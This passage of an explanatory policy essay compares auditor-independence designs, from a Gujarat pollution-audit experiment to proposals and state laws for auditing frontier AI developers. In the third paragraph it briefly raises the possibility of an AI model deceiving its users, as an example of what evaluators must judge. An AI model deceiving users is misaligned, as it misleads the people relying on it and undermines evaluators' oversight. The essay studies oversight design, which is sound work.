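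Under the new system, each plant received a randomly assigned auditor, who was paid a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians visited unannounced to repeat a random sample of the measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot), but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Of every 100 plants, 93 passed and 41 were clean. If auditors never failed a clean plant by mistake, a pass raised the chance that a plant was clean from 41% to only 44%.

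Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it wasn't. If the same reduction applied to particulates and plants polluted as much as before, about 10 plants in 100 would wrongly pass instead of 52, and a plant that passed would have an 80% chance of being clean. The plants also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly at the plants that hadn't hired them, so the difference came more from the auditors' incentives than from their characters.

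The experiment doesn't show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and rechecks together. The fixed fee was also higher than plants usually paid, so auditors could afford more careful work. And a chimney reading is easier to recheck than an evaluation of an AI model. Two technicians with good instruments should get similar readings, while two honest evaluators could disagree about whether a model would deceive its users.

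### Designs for AI audits

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outside auditors should have deep access to private information so they can verify developers' safety and security claims. They propose four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, and the highest would let an auditor rule out significant deception by the company. They think the top two levels are not yet technically feasible.

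They recommend that payment not depend on the result, that lead auditors own no shares in the company, and that people wait before moving between developers and auditors. They also say that if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst about what it is hiding. Under their proposal, companies could correct factual errors and redact the public version of the report, but their boards would receive the full one.

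Brundage and colleagues don't settle who should pay auditors. They recognize that an auditor paid a fixed fee may still hope for repeat work, and they call for progress by the end of 2026 on other ways to pay. Financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of their fees. A firm that audited only five AI developers that paid equal fees would get 20% of its fees from each, so it would need other clients to stay under either limit.

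Kalkar and colleagues propose something closer to the Gujarat system. Developers would have to pay into a common fund, and a separate administrator would choose and pay the evaluator. A developer could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict of interest but couldn't pick a lenient one. They point to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another.

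They also want the payments to be compulsory. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, but the board still depends on Meta to top up the trust. A fund that developers could stop supporting would have the same weakness.

Under this proposal, evaluators would submit plans, and a committee would choose among the qualified evaluators by competition or rotation. That makes sense when one evaluator understands hacking and another understands biology, but it gives the committee more influence than random assignment would. An oversight body would recheck a random selection of evaluations, the most consequential ones, and any that drew credible complaints.

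Rechecks deter leniency only if they can detect it. Suppose a lenient report would earn an evaluator $2 million in extra work, and being caught would cost it $15 million. If the oversight body rechecks one report in five and always spots leniency, the expected cost is $3 million and leniency doesn't pay. If it spots leniency only half the time, the expected cost is $1.5 million and leniency pays. AI evaluations involve a lot of judgment, so the second case may be more realistic.

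| Dependence | Gujarat experiment | Brundage and colleagues | Kalkar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Removed by the central pool | Reduced; no replacement for company payment yet | Removed by a compulsory fund |
| Access | Reduced, since audits were already compulsory | Reduced by assuming the worst when a company refuses | Reduced by binding arbitration |
| Permission to publish | Not tested; reports went to the regulator | Reduced, though companies can redact | Reduced by a public statement of the overall result |
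| Future business | Mostly removed by random assignment | Reduced by standard contracts and oversight | Mostly removed, because developers don't choose |
| Personal ties | Reduced, because plants couldn't pick a friendly auditor | Reduced by disclosure and waiting periods | Reduced for shares and family; unsolved for shared outlook |

Both proposals come from people who could gain from them. Brundage's co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo, Epoch and Transluce, which could all get more work if audits became common. Chowdhury runs an evaluation company, and she and her co-authors argue for a wider evaluation market that covers everyday uses of AI as well as catastrophic risks. These interests don't refute their arguments, just as a developer's interest doesn't refute its claims, and both groups propose rules that would constrain evaluators too.

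Some outside testing doesn't require a developer's invitation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended safe harbors that would protect good-faith evaluators from legal retaliation. A safe harbor would make researchers less dependent on a developer's goodwill when they test a public model, but it wouldn't give them access to unreleased models or internal records.

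### What California and Illinois require

California passed SB 813 in September 2026. Kalkar and colleagues, who want independent verification organizations to evaluate AI, describe it as the first state framework for designating them. An organization must demonstrate "expertise, independence, and documented methods" to a state agency, but no developer has to hire one. The law can help customers recognize a serious evaluator and may screen out some with obvious financial conflicts, but it doesn't make evaluators less dependent on developers for access or future work. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

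Illinois went further with SB 315, which became law in July. From 2028, it will require large frontier developers to have an annual audit of how they assess catastrophic risks, by auditors who are "competent" and "financially independent" of the developer. Auditors will also depend less on being invited, since developers can't decline to be audited. But if developers can still choose their own auditors, an auditor that wants next year's contract will have the same reason to be lenient as the auditors in Gujarat did.

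A bill before Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require assessments every six months by organizations that the Commerce Department licenses. Unless the bill passes, the first compulsory audits, in Illinois, are more than a year away. Leading developers release a new model about every two months, so each could release six or more before those audits begin.
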